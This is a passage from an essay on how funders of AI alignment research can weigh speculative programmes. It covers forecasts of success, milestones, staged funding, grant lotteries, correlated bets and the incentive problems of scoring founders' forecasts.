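The pilot showed that experts can use the method without training. Two-thirds of the experts liked the method or thought it worth pursuing, leaving aside complaints about the proposals. But FAS had no control group, so the pilot can't show whether the method would choose better projects than an ordinary panel, or even different ones. Each expert saw only one proposal, so a high score could reflect a generous reviewer. FAS also had no money to award, so the forecasts can be checked only if somebody else funds the projects.

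Estimates of impact may cause more trouble than estimates of probability. Before the pilot, FAS asked a few life scientists to score the scientific impact of an average NIH grant, and their scores averaged 5.2, give or take 1.5. A reviewer 1.5 points above that average and another 1.5 points below it differ by a factor of eight in the impact they estimate. By comparison, the trial leaders' correction lowers a 30% chance by a factor of less than two. Alignment researchers would probably disagree about impact at least as much as the life scientists did, since they don't agree on which risks matter most.

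Wu and Dworkin also recommend subtracting the expected utility a project would have if the funder turned it down. They assumed this was zero in the pilot, but AI companies might well do some alignment research anyway. If the testing programme has a 30% chance of success with a grant and a company has a 25% chance of producing the same tests without one, the grant adds only 5 percentage points. A grant that raises the theory's chance of success from 1% to 10% adds 9 points.

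### Rankings, milestones and stages

Asking each team to rank its own ideas avoids inflated odds, and a funder could use the ranking to decide which of a team's ideas to support first. But these rankings can't help the funder choose between teams, and the best evidence for self-rankings, from ICML 2023, concerns finished papers rather than plans.

Forecasts of milestones allow comparisons between teams and give funders feedback within a few years. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts were well calibrated, though those of 90% or more were overconfident. But the 743 forecasts that had come due had a Brier score of 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, because the forecasters were worse at distinguishing successes from failures than at calibration.

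Feedback is slow even for ordinary grants. When GiveWell reviewed the 660 grant forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, only 198 had results. Only 13% of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were for four or more years ahead, so its good calibration is weak evidence of how well it can forecast programmes that last a decade.

Milestones can also be too easy. One expert in the FAS pilot warned that the method rewards teams for setting vague milestones, which they can claim to have reached without achieving much. The expert suggested splitting one such milestone, screening a large library of genes, into five steps that a funder could check separately. An alignment team could similarly replace "develop a method for detecting deception" with a required success rate on models that weren't used to develop the method.

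In staged funding, the funder uses milestones to decide whether to continue a programme. Suppose a programme costs $10 million and has a 7% chance of success. The funder spends the first $1 million on a test that 90% of programmes that would eventually succeed pass, along with 20% of those that would not. About a quarter of programmes pass, and about a quarter of those succeed. Stopping the programmes that fail the test reduces the average cost per success from $143 million to $51 million.

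This works even if the founders' forecasts are far too high, but it needs an informative test. If 80% of the programmes that would eventually fail also passed the test, the cost per success would be $131 million, hardly better than funding everything in full. Research on sparse autoencoders had useful tests. Arb Research lists a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the approach lower priority. A theory of how models form goals may have no comparable test for years.

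Frequent tests could also discourage ambitious work. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional research comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. A funder might therefore use a few demanding tests, several years apart, for programmes whose early results provide little information.

### Lotteries and a spread of bets

Lotteries suit proposals that reviewers cannot reliably rank. Wang cites an analysis of 2,705 Australian grant applications, which found that 59% of the 620 winners would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. Only 9% of all applications would have won every time. In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has reviewers remove weak applications, then chooses among the rest by ballot. Applicants favour the ballot by about two to one.

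A lottery limited to proposals with similar scores keeps most of the information in reviewers' scores, which a lottery among all proposals would waste, and saves the panel from arguing over differences it can't see. With enough cases, comparing the winners with the losers would also show how much difference the money made, but few alignment funders have that many similar proposals.

Spreading money over several programmes raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but only if they can fail for different reasons. Five independent programmes with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same theory of how AI models work, which has a 20% chance of being true, and that each programme has a 50% chance of success if the theory is true. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 19%.

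Wu and Dworkin's method divides a programme's chance of success into the chance that the desired result is possible at all and the chance that the team's method will achieve it. This can help a funder notice when programmes with different methods are partly the same bet because they depend on the same result being possible.

### Discounting founders or distrusting reviewers

Some funders would respond to this evidence by discounting confident founders' claims and favouring work they can test. One reason to do so is the optimizer's curse, because a founder's estimate attracts attention partly by being high and is therefore likely to be too high. Another is that trial leaders were much too confident about both results and deadlines. Testable work also lets a funder correct its mistakes, which matters more when the initial choice is unreliable.

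This policy could exclude the most valuable research if the hardest problems are also the hardest to measure. It could also steer researchers towards questions that merely look tractable. Effort already seems uneven. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are improving models' behaviour through further training, but only 10 to 50 are working on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Even that smaller field has measurable results, so programmes without measurable results may attract even fewer people.

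Other funders distrust reviewers and look for ideas that panels neglect. The researchers who rated alignment proposals for TASTE agreed with each other little more often than chance, so rejection by a panel is weak evidence against an idea. Wang cites studies in which evaluators marked down work far from their own and negative information from one reviewer disproportionately influenced a group.

Wu (2023), in *Risk and Reward in Peer Review*, adds that averaging scores can hurt divisive proposals. The NIH's scale runs from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). If only proposals averaging 2 or better receive funding, one with four scores of 1 and one of 7 averages 2.2 and is rejected. The enthusiastic reviewers can't offset the 7 because they can't give a score better than 1.

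Funders who use their discretion do not necessarily do worse. Programme directors at ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, tend to choose proposals on which reviewers disagree. According to Wang, this did not significantly harm the projects' short-term performance. But in Wang's own comparison of rejected ICLR papers, unusually strong support from one reviewer was no better a guide to later citations than a lottery. Doubts about review panels are therefore a better reason to use lotteries or fund a wider range of projects than to back a founder who has one passionate supporter.

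The disagreement depends partly on how much speculative programmes vary in real value. If a few are worth hundreds of times more than the rest and somebody can recognise them even slightly better than chance, a funder should accept many failures. If their real values are similar and the estimates are mostly error, a funder should discount the boldest claims most. Neither side has data that could settle this. They can still agree on some decisions, because a funder can doubt both a founder's 30% estimate and a panel's reasons for rejecting the idea.

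### Objections to relying on this evidence

Evidence about citations and trials may not transfer to alignment. A paper can gain citations without making AI safer, and a conference decision arrives within months, while effects on safety may take much longer to judge. This is a good reason not to treat the 18% or the 7% in the example as real estimates, but it is a weaker objection to the optimizer's curse, which affects any ranking based on imperfect estimates. titotal points out that replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds another source of error without removing the curse.

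Alignment funders would produce better evidence if they recorded forecasts for the programmes they reject as well as those they support. Some rejected programmes will go ahead with other funding, and their results would show whether the funder had judged them correctly.

Paying for forecasts, or basing grants on them, could distort the answers. A Brier score rewards honesty only if nothing else depends on the forecast. Suppose a founder believes that a programme has a 10% chance of success but says 30%. The exaggeration adds $(0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04$ to the expected Brier score. If the funder deducts $10,000 per point, this costs the founder $400 on average, which is trivial beside a grant of $1 million.

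Funders can reduce this problem by taking forecasts from people who gain nothing from the grant. Wu suggests that public agencies first collect such forecasts alongside ordinary reviews, without using the forecasts to make decisions, and then compare the projects each method would have chosen. This design would also provide the control group that the FAS pilot lacked.

Rewarding accurate predictions can change which projects researchers propose. A Good Science Project essay argues that reviewers should state probabilities, because a "skeptical" reviewer might mean a 20% chance of success or anything below 90%. A reader replied that scoring predictions could push researchers towards goals so vague that they can't clearly fail, even though a clinical trial with a 5% chance of success can be a better investment than vague exploratory work.

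Prediction markets also work less well for speculative programmes because they give people poor incentives to forecast distant or unlikely events. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* and suggests paying experts directly instead.

That comment replied to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, in which a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold says that funders in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with little to show for it. The institute's chief executive answered that much of the benefit is confidential, but gave some public examples, including an institute forecasting tournament that helped to inspire a call for better AI benchmarks from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

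The critic is right that there is little evidence that forecasting improves decisions. In the same discussion, a researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform knew of no randomised trials of its benefits, though one was in progress. Wu and Dworkin noted in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's forecasts did not directly influence its funding decisions. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, but it still makes some grants for forecasting, and its grantmakers still forecast the results of their own grants.

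Most of the criticism concerns money for websites, tournaments and research organisations. A grantmaker who writes down a probability and checks it later spends very little, so even a small benefit makes the practice worthwhile. The critic's argument about risky giving also applies to alignment funders. If they justify a programme by the chance of a huge success, they should also decide in advance how little progress would make them stop funding it.
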